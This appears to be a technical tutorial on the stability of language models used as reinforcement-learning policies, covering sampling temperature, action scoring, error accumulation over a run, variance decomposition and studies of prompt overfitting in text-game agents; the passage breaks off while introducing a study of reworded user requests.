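# Stability of language models used as decision policies in reinforcement learning

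## How a language model chooses actions, and where variation enters

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, the *agent*, acts in an *environment*, such as a board game, a simulated house, a web shop or a computer's command line. At every step the environment has a *state*, which is everything about it that affects what can happen next. The agent usually receives only a partial description of the state, the *observation*. For example, the description of a room does not list what is inside a closed drawer. The agent then takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. One complete attempt at a task is a *run*, and its sequence of observations and actions is its *trajectory*.

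The goal of learning is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run. Most formulations make late rewards count for less, by multiplying them by powers of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a point earned at the tenth step adds only about 0.39 to the return, so a detour lowers the return even when the run ends well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), on tuning language models to human preferences, notes that practitioners in that field set γ to 1, which means no discounting, because they optimise each response as a whole.

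A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | o) for action a and observation o. Policy-gradient methods are the training methods most relevant to language models. They run the current policy several times, then adjust its parameters so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more probable and the others less. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move those probabilities.

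Most reinforcement learning starts from a random policy, which performs badly for much of its early training. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, give this as a reason to start from a language model instead, since its training text already includes much about everyday tasks such as chopping tomatoes.

### A kitchen, as text

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained language models on household games in which the agent reads a description of a scene, picks from a list of commands and earns points for successful actions. Condensed, one of their opening situations reaches the model roughly like this:

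> **Goal:** clean the kitchen
> **Observation:** an empty fridge; an open cupboard with a bottle of cold water in it; an empty oven; a dining table with a clean mug on it
> **Inventory:** nothing
> **Possible actions:** close fridge / close cupboard / close oven / take bottle / take mug
> **Next action:**

The game does not require this layout. A *prompt formulation* is the template that turns a goal and an observation into text, and Aissi and colleagues wrote several for the same situation. One lists the actions first, another puts the goal first, a third wraps every part in opening and closing tags, as in an XML file, and a fourth is a paragraph of ordinary prose. Aissi and colleagues assume in their formal set-up that all the formulations preserve information, meaning that the best possible policy could earn the same return with any of them. Their own example fits this assumption imperfectly,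 because the prose version opens with a few lines about a messy house whose objects belong in their proper places, and the plainer versions leave these lines out.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model does not handle commands as units. It works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, it computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the *softmax* function turns those scores into probabilities:

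$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the *temperature*. A high value flattens the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four candidate next tokens, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first four columns of probabilities below come from the tutorial. The last column, calculated here, is one minus the sum of their squares.

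| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Chance that two independent draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a temperature of 1.0 throughout because it is the default of most providers. The scores in the table are invented. Temperature matters when the leading candidates have similar scores, but on an easy decision a real model may put nearly all the probability on one token, and temperature then has little effect.

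*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token instead of sampling one. People also call it temperature zero. The temperature formula is undefined at zero because it would divide by zero, so software implements that setting as greedy decoding.

### Two ways to get an action out of a language model

The obvious way to get an action from a language model is to let it generate text freely and have a program extract the command. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) describes this in two steps: sample a piece of text, then apply an extraction function that maps it either to a valid action or to a special symbol for "no valid action". Free generation lets the model reason before it gives a command, but it also lets the model give commands that the environment does not accept. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from ALFWorld,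 a benchmark of text-based household tasks, in which the agent has to put a pillow on an armchair. Standing at the bed, the agent issues "pick up pillow 1", and the environment responds that nothing happens. The agent has to ask for help before it issues "take pillow 1 from bed 1", which works. It was trying to do the right thing both times, but using the wrong verb wasted two steps.

Tan and colleagues describe a worse failure in a cooking game. A model asked for a tomato and lettuce salad may keep trying to pick up cucumber and pepper, which are not in the game. Listing the permitted actions in the prompt helped only partly, because most models of the time, especially smaller ones, did not reliably keep to the list.

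The other way is to score the permitted actions. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, took this route, and Tan and colleagues followed. The model never generates anything. For each action on the list, the program reads off the probability that the model would produce exactly those tokens after the prompt, multiplying token by token, and then divides by the total over the list:

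$$P(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{P(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} P(b \mid s)}$$

Here s is the prompt and w₁ to w_N are the tokens of action a. (Both papers write the division as a softmax over log probabilities, which comes to the same thing.)

Suppose that in the kitchen the five commands, in the order of the list, have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. These add up to 0.12, and normalisation discards the remaining 0.88, which belongs to texts that are not commands. The policy then takes the mug with probability 0.42 and the bottle with probability 0.25. If a small change of wording lowers the mug's text probability from 0.05 to 0.03 and leaves the others unchanged, the mug and the bottle tie at 0.30. The mug's text probability has fallen by two percentage points but its action probability has fallen by twelve, because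 normalisation magnifies changes in the commands' probabilities.

Scoring guarantees a valid action, but the model has to process every candidate separately at every step. This was slow enough that Carta and colleagues spread the work over several copies of the model. Longer commands also tend to score lower because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so implementations usually correct for length. Intermediate designs let the model generate the action but set the probability of every forbidden token to zero.

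The same model therefore yields different policies depending on the system around it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the policy as the model's probabilities for the next token, so each token is an action. This definition suits the tuning of chat models because, as Carta and colleagues observe, there is no external environment and the next state is the previous text plus the new token. For an agent in a kitchen, the definition in *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) is more useful. It defines the policy as the distribution of actions that reach the environment, so an action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that produce it. On this definition, the policy is the language model together with its prompt and decoding settings, and changing any of the three may change the policy.

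### Predicting the world instead of acting in it

A language model can also predict how the environment will respond to an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, distinguishes a policy, which maps states to actions, from a *world model*, which maps a state and an action to the next state. An agent can use a world model to try out an action before taking it, or to train without the real environment.

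Li and colleagues trained language models to act as world models. The world model receives the history of a run and the agent's latest command, then generates the environment's reply and a one or a zero for whether the task is complete. In the pillow task, when the agent went to the bed, the world model reproduced the real game's reply word for word. The reply consisted of an arrival message and a list of what was on the bed, which was a book, a laptop and two pillows. The model could not have guessed these items from the task alone, so the researchers gave it a full inventory of the house at the start, which the acting agent did not receive.

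A world model of this kind is also a language model with a prompt and decoding settings, so anything that makes a policy vary can make the world model vary too. An agent trained inside it encounters that variation as if it were a property of the environment being simulated.

### One decision, from the room to the next room

Go back to the kitchen and follow a single step.

Variation enters before the agent acts, because many environments randomize their starting conditions. ALFWorld, for instance, changes the positions and contents of objects from one game to the next. Two runs of the same task may therefore start with different layouts, so a careful comparison has to fix the layout or average over many.

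Next, the template turns the scene into a prompt. Variation enters here through *prompt formulation*, which includes details much smaller than layout. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collects earlier findings that spacing, punctuation, capital letters and the order of examples can all shift a model's performance substantially. Tan and colleagues report that "pick up the tomato" is a better name for an action than "pick up tomato", because without the article the model gives "tomato" an extremely low probability. They also found that repeating a noun in the observation raises the probability of actions that mention it, so a designer who names an object twice for clarity unintentionally biases the policy towards it.

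The model then computes its scores. In principle this is fixed arithmetic, but rounding and the order of operations can differ between two runs, for example when a server batches the request with other users' requests. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities, which is called *numerical nondeterminism*. For this reason, even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical output in practice.

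If the system samples, it then draws a token at random. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this intentional randomness, which a designer chooses, from implementation randomness, which persists when sampling is off. Intentional randomness is easier to control because software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model will generate identical text if they have the same starting seed, prompt and arithmetic. Fixing the seed does not prevent differences in the arithmetic or changes to a web page the model reads.

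Suppose the token drawn is "take", which begins two of the five commands. The following tokens decide between the bottle and the mug. A parser then extracts the command, and may retry or fall back on a default if the text is malformed. The environment's response may again introduce *environmental randomness*, because a live database, a search engine or a person can answer the same command differently on different days. To exclude this, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* gave its agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model's side.

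The agent now holds either a mug or a bottle. The next observation reflects that, and so does every later prompt in the run.

### Three things that "instability" can mean

*Wording sensitivity* is a change in a policy's actions or success when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. *Run-to-run variation* is the difference between independent runs of the same agent on the same task, with the same prompt and settings. *Training instability* is a swing or collapse in performance from one update to the next during training. Tan and colleagues saw this when they updated their policy several times on the same data, so they began discarding each sample after one use.

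A policy can vary between repeated runs without being sensitive to how the prompt is written, and the reverse is also possible. A greedy policy might choose the mug every time it receives the same prompt, yet switch to the bottle when the list of actions moves to the top. A sampled policy might assign the same probabilities to its actions under every wording, including 0.42 to the mug, and still choose different actions on different runs. The two kinds of variation are easy to confuse in an experiment. An experimenter who tries each of four wordings once and gets four different trajectories has not shown that wording had an effect, since four runs with one wording might have differed as much.

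Training can also make a policy sensitive to prompt wording, even when training is stable and the learning curve looks healthy. Aissi and colleagues call it *prompt overfitting* when a policy trained with one prompt formulation earns markedly less reward with another that carries the same information.

Variation is not in itself a fault. Policy-gradient training learns only from actions that the policy takes, so if the policy always reaches for the bottle, it never gets evidence about the mug. Training therefore needs some randomness, usually called exploration. Even after training, several actions may be equally good. If the bottle and the mug both have to be moved, the order makes no difference, and a policy that chooses the order at random earns the same return as one that always uses the same order. Counting differing actions would classify the random policy as unstable, even though its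 returns show no problem. Variation does matter when one of the choices wastes steps or cannot be undone, as when a support agent looks up the order in one run and denies the refund in the next.

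## Theory: what a small change in action probabilities does to a whole run

### A near-tie between two actions

Suppose that the agent in the kitchen is choosing between only two actions, taking the mug and taking the bottle, and that each is a single token. The softmax then depends only on the gap between their raw scores, which the literature calls *logits*:

$$P(\text{mug}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{gap}/T}}$$

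With a gap of 0.2 in the mug's favour and a temperature of 1, the policy takes the mug with probability 0.55. If rewording the prompt changes the gap to −0.3, the probability falls to 0.43.

The usual measure of such a change is *total variation*, which *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) defines as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Here it is 0.12. If both versions of the policy use the same random number to pick an action, they can be set up to pick different actions for only 12% of such numbers.

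A greedy policy, by contrast, switches from always taking the mug to always taking the bottle after the rewording. The table shows what happens between these extremes.

| Decoding | P(mug), original wording | P(mug), reworded | Total variation | Chance that two runs with the original wording differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 50% |
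| Temperature 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 48% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 21% |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Greedy decoding removes the sampling noise, but it makes an agent more sensitive to wording when actions are nearly tied and less sensitive when they are not. If the rewording had moved the gap from 3 to 2.5, the sampling policy's action probabilities would have shifted by about 0.03 and the greedy policy would not have changed. The overall effect of greedy decoding on sensitivity to wording therefore depends on how many of the agent's decisions are close.

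When two actions are nearly equally likely, comparing single runs shows almost nothing about the effect of rewording the prompt. At temperature 1, two runs with the original prompt choose different actions 50% of the time, while a run with the original prompt and a run with the reworded one do so 51% of the time. An experimenter would need thousands of pairs of runs to detect that difference.

### How differences accumulate over a run

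If two runs choose the same action with probability 0.98 at every step, the chance that they have not diverged after 20 steps is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. After 50 steps it is 36%. For 90% of pairs to match for 20 steps, per-step agreement would have to be about 0.995. Even 0.98 is hard to reach for two independent runs of one sampling policy, because the policy must give its most likely action a probability of about 0.99.

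The multiplication assumes that runs which have not yet split keep the same 2% chance of splitting at each step. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can break this assumption. If agreement is perfect on half the tasks and 0.96 per step on the other half, the average at the first step is still 0.98, but 72% of pairs have not split after 20 steps.

Measured agreement between runs does not look constant from step to step. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks and compared the runs in pairs. For the Llama model, agreement in the action sequence was 0.38 at the first step, 0.27 at the second and 0.13 at the third. With a constant rate, the figures would have stayed at 0.38 or, if they are cumulative, fallen to 0.14 and then 0.05. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps, whereas a constant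 2% chance of diverging at each of 20 steps would put only about 12% of them there. A much higher constant chance could also produce that concentration, so this result is stronger evidence against a low constant rate than against constant rates in general.

An early split between two runs can change the outcome, though it does not always. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two greedy runs of one model on the same bug in Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run's reasoning turned to searching for a particular class and the other's to checking the source code. The first run searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. This one case was chosen because the outcomes were opposite, so it shows how a split can grow but not how often that happens.

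How much a changed action harms a run depends first on whether the agent can undo it. If any mistake makes the whole run fail, an agent with accuracy p at each step completes t steps with probability pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula and states that it assumes constant, independent step accuracy and no self-correction. The number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s is then ln s / ln p. An agent with 0.98 accuracy has about an even chance of finishing a 34-step task, and raising accuracy to 0.99 extends that to 69 steps.

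Recovering from mistakes can make an agent much more likely to be on track late in a run. Suppose an agent slips off track with probability 0.02 per step. After 20 steps, it has a 67% chance of being on track if it can't recover, and a 91% chance if it gets back with probability 0.2 per step. A language model never recovers completely, though, because the record of the detour stays in its prompt even after it undoes the mistake, for example by putting a mug back on the table.

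Errors in that record can make a model less accurate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived, so the task needed no planning. The more errors the researchers planted in the history, the lower the models' accuracy was at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. The calculation that assumes independent errors is therefore too optimistic for models whose mistakes make further mistakes more likely, but it may be about right for others.

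Some disagreements don't matter because the two actions are equivalent. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) account for this in their measure of disagreement. They score the pair of actions at each step 0 if equivalent, 1 if contradictory and 0.5 if the relation is unclear, then add up the scores, giving later steps less weight. In the earlier example with 2% disagreement per step, if three quarters of the disagreements were between equivalent actions, 90% of pairs of runs would still be doing effectively the same thing after 20 steps.

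*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, describes two groups of repeated runs in which a Llama agent passed every time even though its orders differed. The differences were only in the orders' labels, and the code that identifies what was ordered stayed the same. The same agent diverged in only one of the 11 groups that it never passed, so agreement between runs is not evidence that the agent is right.

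### From actions to returns: the performance-difference lemma

Two runs of the same policy can diverge at the first step, but the policy has only one expected return. Rewording the prompt creates a second policy, whose expected return may be different. The *performance-difference lemma* in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives that difference exactly.

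It needs three definitions. The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under the original policy π. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The *advantage* A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better action a is than what π does on average. Write J for the expected return from the start of a run and π′ for the second policy. Then

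$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The new policy's expected return minus the old policy's equals the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages over the actions the new policy takes. An advantage is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, s and s′ are the current and next states, and V is the old policy's value function. When these terms are discounted and summed along a run, each γV(s′) cancels the −V(s) of the following step. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start.

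Suppose that taking the mug leads to an expected return of 0.8 and taking the bottle to 0.6, and that the rewording affects only this near-tied decision. Under the original sampling policy the value is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.71, so the mug has an advantage of 0.09 and the bottle of −0.11. The reworded policy's expected advantage is 0.43 × 0.09 − 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ −0.024, so its expected return is about 0.024 lower. The greedy policy switches from the mug to the bottle and loses the full 0.2. The model may give two actions nearly equal scores even when one leads to a much lower return.

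The lemma also accounts for the earlier complications. Equivalent actions have equal action values, so switching between them doesn't change the expected return. A mistake has a slightly negative advantage if the agent can easily repair it and a strongly negative one if it can't. For the lemma to apply to a language model, the "state" has to include the history in the prompt as well as the room, since the history affects what the model does next.

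An upper limit on the difference follows in two steps. Suppose that the two policies are within total variation e in every state, and that no advantage exceeds A in absolute value. The old policy's expected advantage over itself is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing:

$$\left|\sum_a \pi'(a|s)A_\pi(s,a)\right| = \left|\sum_a \big(\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\big)A_\pi(s,a)\right| \le 2eA$$

The factor 2 appears because total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. Each step therefore contributes at most 2eA, and the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ):

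$$|J(\pi')-J(\pi)| \le \frac{2eA}{1-\gamma}$$

For a task with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, H replaces 1/(1 − γ), by the finite version of the lemma in Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021). (The counterpart for errors in a world model is the simulation lemma.)

This bound describes a severe worst case. It assumes that the policies differ by the full e in every state, that the advantage is as large as possible each time, and that every change is for the worse. With e = 0.02, 20 steps, and a total reward between 0 and 1, so that A is at most 1, it allows a difference of 0.8. The accumulation argument gives a tighter bound. If the two policies are run with the same random numbers, for both the actions and the environment, at least 67% of their runs are identical, so their expected returns can differ by at most 0.33. This is still a worst case, because it assumes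 that the returns differ by the full 1 whenever two runs diverge.

The bound does not account for where the policies differ. A rewording may change behaviour only in rooms that the agent hardly ever enters, but a maximum over all states gives those rooms full weight. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) replaces the maximum with an average over the states that the old policy visits. Its result bounds the error in estimating the new policy's return from the old policy's runs, with a penalty that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². The earlier bound also does not show whether the return rises or falls, and a rewording can just as well raise it.

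As outputs get longer, worst-case error bounds soon become too loose to be useful. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat each token as a step and bound the error of the same kind of estimate. For 4,096 tokens and a very small divergence at each one, the classical bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the divergence, but these are still too large to guarantee anything at that length. They also prove that a small total divergence over a sequence, averaged over runs, does not limit the largest divergence at one token, because a large divergence can occur in a context that almost never comes up.

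### Dividing the variance between wording and sampling

Expected returns are only part of the matter, because returns also vary around them. For a fixed task, let G be the return and F a prompt formulation picked at random from some set. The *law of total variance* splits the variance of G exactly in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_F\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid F]\big)}_{\text{between formulations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid F)\big]}_{\text{within a formulation}}$$

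In a hypothetical case where success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the reward under a formulation with success probability p has variance p(1 − p).

| Formulation | Success probability | Variance within it | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions first | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Goal first | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Tagged | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Prose | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.205** | **0.035** |

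The total variance is 0.24, and wording accounts for only 15% of it, even though the best formulation succeeds 50 percentage points more often than the worst. A large effect can account for a small share of the variance because individual successes and failures are so noisy. If greedy decoding made the first three formulations always succeed and the last always fail, the total variance would fall to about 0.19, and all of it would come from wording.

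Repeated runs with one formulation measure only the variance within that formulation. Measuring the variance between formulations requires several formulations and several runs of each, because an average over M runs is itself noisy. As *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives for a related statistic, the variance of such averages is the between-formulation variance plus the within-formulation variance divided by M. In the invented case, one run per formulation would give an expected variance of 0.24, nearly seven times the true between-formulation variance of 0.035. Ten runs per formulation would give 0.056, and the experimenter can subtract the estimated noise to recover 0.035.

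Published designs do not always measure sampling noise and wording sensitivity in comparable ways. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise with ten seeds of one prompt, and wording sensitivity with 30 prompt variants at temperature zero. Each measurement is reasonable, but they describe different policies, since greedy decoding can enlarge or erase the effect of wording, so they cannot be added into one total. *Brittlebench* (2026) defines a three-way split into test item difficulty, wording and run-to-run variation, but uses a two-way version and therefore treats its figure for wording as an upper bound.

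The split also depends on which formulations go into the set. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all formulations to measure the same thing, with the same task content and answer format. Adding a formulation that omits a necessary fact would inflate the wording part without showing any sensitivity to wording.

No theorem determines how much of the variation comes from the prompt's wording and how much from sampling. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the answers and repeated sampling explained 11%. For fluency, prompts explained 4% and sampling 34%. Most of the remaining variance came from the choice of model. These figures show that the balance can reverse when only the outcome measure changes,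 but they don't isolate sensitivity to wording, because the prompts were not all paraphrases of one request. For an agent, theory also doesn't determine how often decisions are close, how far a rewording moves the scores, or whether its effects at successive steps add up or cancel. The effects could easily all go in the same direction, because the new wording stays in the prompt for the whole run.

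## Experiments that change only the wording: agents acting through text

In their study of prompt overfitting, Aissi and colleagues tested how far rewording shifts the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning. They kept the games and the rewards fixed and changed only the prompt template.

### Training with one template, testing with another

Their two games test different abilities. TWC, the household game of the kitchen example, requires common sense, because the agent has to work out where each misplaced object belongs. The researchers used its medium level, with one room and two or three objects, because untrained models already succeeded 73% to 90% of the time at the easy level. BabyAI-Text requires the agent to explore a grid of walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. It has six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and its observations are sentences like "You see a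 purple box 2 steps left".

The main experiments used three small language models: Flan-T5 with 78 million parameters, Flan-T5 with 780 million, and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. Each chose its action by scoring the permitted commands. Aissi and colleagues trained the models with PPO for 500,000 steps with each of five random seeds. They trained some models on only the actions-first template and others on all four templates (actions first, goal first, tagged and prose), with a template chosen at random for each run.

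Training with the actions-first template worked well by the usual standard. In the household game, both Flan-T5 models succeeded more than 90% of the time with that template, while untrained models had managed at most 45%. When the researchers then changed the template without further training, success fell by roughly 30 percentage points in the worst cases, which were the prose template in the household game and the tagged template in the grid game. Missing information can't explain the drop with the prose template, because it includes everything in the training template and adds more.

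The success rate also doesn't measure all of the damage, because a run with wasted actions still counts as a success if the agent finishes the task. In one example, the 780M model needed the fewest actions with the template it was trained on. With the tagged template, it went back and forth between two actions four times before finishing the task.

Even so, most of what the models learned did carry over to the other templates, as the averages over all four show. (The last column belongs to a remedy described below.)

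| Game and model | Untrained | Trained with one template | Trained with all four | One template plus contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 78M | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Household, 780M | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Grid, 78M | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Grid, 780M | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

In the household game, the 78M model had an average success rate of 80% across the four templates. If it succeeded at least 90% of the time with its training template, it averaged at most about 77% with the other three. That is a real loss, but without training its average was 28%. These policies were still quite useful outside their training template, although the word "overfitting" may suggest otherwise.

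Training seems to have created the sensitivity in the 780M model, but the 78M model already had it. Aissi and colleagues applied a chi-squared test, which gives the probability of seeing gaps between templates at least as large as those observed if all four were equally good. Before training, the 780M model was equally mediocre with every template, and the probability was 0.99 in both games. After training with one template, it did much better with some templates than with others. The probability was then 0.0015 in the grid game and 0.045 in the household game, which is only just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. For the 78M model, the probability was below 0.001 in both games before any training.

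Aissi and colleagues trained two larger models in the household game, using only the actions-first template. These models had the same problem, but it was milder.

| Model | Actions first (trained) | Goal first | Tagged | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Llama lost the most, 18 points, when the prompt's lines were reordered, and the least when the whole prompt was rewritten as prose. Flan-T5 lost the most with prose and the least with reordering. A rewording that looks drastic to a human reader therefore does not reliably hurt a particular model more than one that looks minor. The training template can also matter. The 78M model struggled in the grid game with most templates but did very well when it trained with prose.

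### What happens inside the network

A language model turns its prompt into *vectors*, lists of numbers that it uses to compute the probabilities of the actions. Aissi and colleagues compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Different situations written in the same template had a similarity of about 0.99, while the same situation written in different templates averaged 0.38 in the 78M model, 0.47 in the 780M model and 0.55 in GPT-Neo. These figures are for untrained models, and training with one template hardly changed them. On a two-dimensional map of GPT-Neo's vectors for 100 household situations, the vectors from each template formed a separate cluster.

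When models trained with all four templates, their success in the household game no longer differed detectably between templates, even though their vectors stayed just as far apart (0.37 for the 78M model). A model can evidently learn the right actions separately for each template. This counts against the simple explanation that an agent fails with a new template because it doesn't recognise a familiar situation there. Clustering by template may explain why a skill fails to transfer, but it doesn't by itself make a policy inconsistent.

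It is also easy to read too much into the 0.99 similarity between vectors, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time must be telling different situations apart. The vectors probably share a large component from the template, while much smaller differences determine the action.

A different measurement suggests that the position of information in the prompt affects which parts the model relies on. Aissi and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to the choice of action. The untrained 78M model relied mainly on the list of possible actions with the actions-first and tagged templates, which present the information in the same order, and mainly on the inventory with the goal-first template. Training with the actions-first template shifted the emphasis to the goal when the model read that template, but the emphasis still varied between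 templates.

### Pulling the representations together

The remedy that Aissi and colleagues propose works on the vectors directly. It adds a *contrastive loss* to training, which is a penalty that is large when things that should be close together are far apart. Write s and s′ for two different situations, and zᵢ(s) for the vector of situation s in template i. The penalty for templates i and j is

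$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \|z_i(s)-z_j(s)\|^2 - \|z_i(s)-z_i(s')\|^2 + 1\right)\right]$$

The first squared distance is between two versions of one situation, and the second is between two situations in the same template. The penalty is zero only when the first is smaller than the second by at least 1. Suppose the two versions of the kitchen are at squared distance 4, while the kitchen and another room, both in the actions-first template, are at 0.5. The penalty is then 4 − 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. If training changes the distances to 0.5 and 2, the sum is negative and the penalty is zero. Without the comparison to another situation, the model could minimize the loss by giving every situation the same vector, which would leave it no basis for choosing an action.

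The total loss is the ordinary PPO loss plus half the average of C over all pairs of templates. The agent still plays only with the actions-first template. The software uses the other three to rewrite situations from those runs, then compares the vectors.

Aissi and colleagues got success rates of 0.91 to 0.97 across the four templates when they applied the loss to the vector of the prompt's first token, and 0.66 to 0.85 when they applied it to the average over all tokens. GPT-Neo processes text from left to right, so its first token carries no information about the rest of the prompt. For this model, the researchers put a special token at the front and let only that token attend to the whole prompt.

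As intended, the loss made the vectors for different templates more similar, raising similarity to about 0.81 in both Flan-T5 models and 0.94 in GPT-Neo. It also gave the best average success in the household game. The grid results were less favourable. The 780M model did slightly worse than after training with all four templates (0.82 against 0.85), the 78M model's performance still varied between templates, and GPT-Neo performed similarly on three templates but worse on the prose one.

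A template absent from training is a better test of either method. Aissi and colleagues wrote a fifth template for the household game, with new section names, a new order and an extra block of context. The table gives success with this template, using the ranges they report.

| Model | Trained with all four templates | One template plus contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
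| Flan-T5 780M | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |

The contrastive loss did better in all three models, though the ranges overlap for the 780M model. After training with all four templates, both Flan-T5 models did significantly worse on the new template than on the ones used in training. GPT-Neo had no such gap after the same training, but only because it did about equally poorly on every template. Similar scores across templates are therefore not enough to recommend a policy.

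Training with all four templates gives each template only a quarter of the runs, which may make the comparison unfair to that method. However, the learning curves had levelled off for every method, so more of the same training might not have helped much. A more serious weakness is that the fifth template is not very new, since it opens with the same lines about a messy house as the prose template, which both methods had used.

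Aissi and colleagues also asked their models questions about the household game. On counting objects, accuracy was 9% without training, 13% after training with one template, 25% with all four and 52% with the contrastive loss. On multiple-choice questions about which object suits a task, accuracy was close to 50% in the first three cases and 63% with the contrastive loss. They conclude that the loss helps a model learn more about its environment. But the questions are also prompts in an unfamiliar format, so part of the gain may come from the models handling new formats better.

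The main limit of the study is its scale. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, Aissi and colleagues tried the remedy only on models of up to 1.3 billion, and the experiments still took more than 17,000 GPU hours. Five templates and two text games are a narrow sample. The agents also scored short commands directly. An agent that first writes out its reasoning might be less affected because it could restate an unfamiliar prompt in its own words, but it might not be, since its reasoning also depends on the prompt.

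### Rewording the user's request

An agent's designer can leave the template unchanged after training but can't control how users phrase their requests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested reworded requests on agents built from general-purpose models with no training for the task. They covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and also ran the original tasks repeatedly.

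Rabanser and colleagues took their tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which are factual and take several steps to answer, often with web browsing, files or code. The final answer must match the reference answer almost exactly. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, for instance by changing a booking, and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

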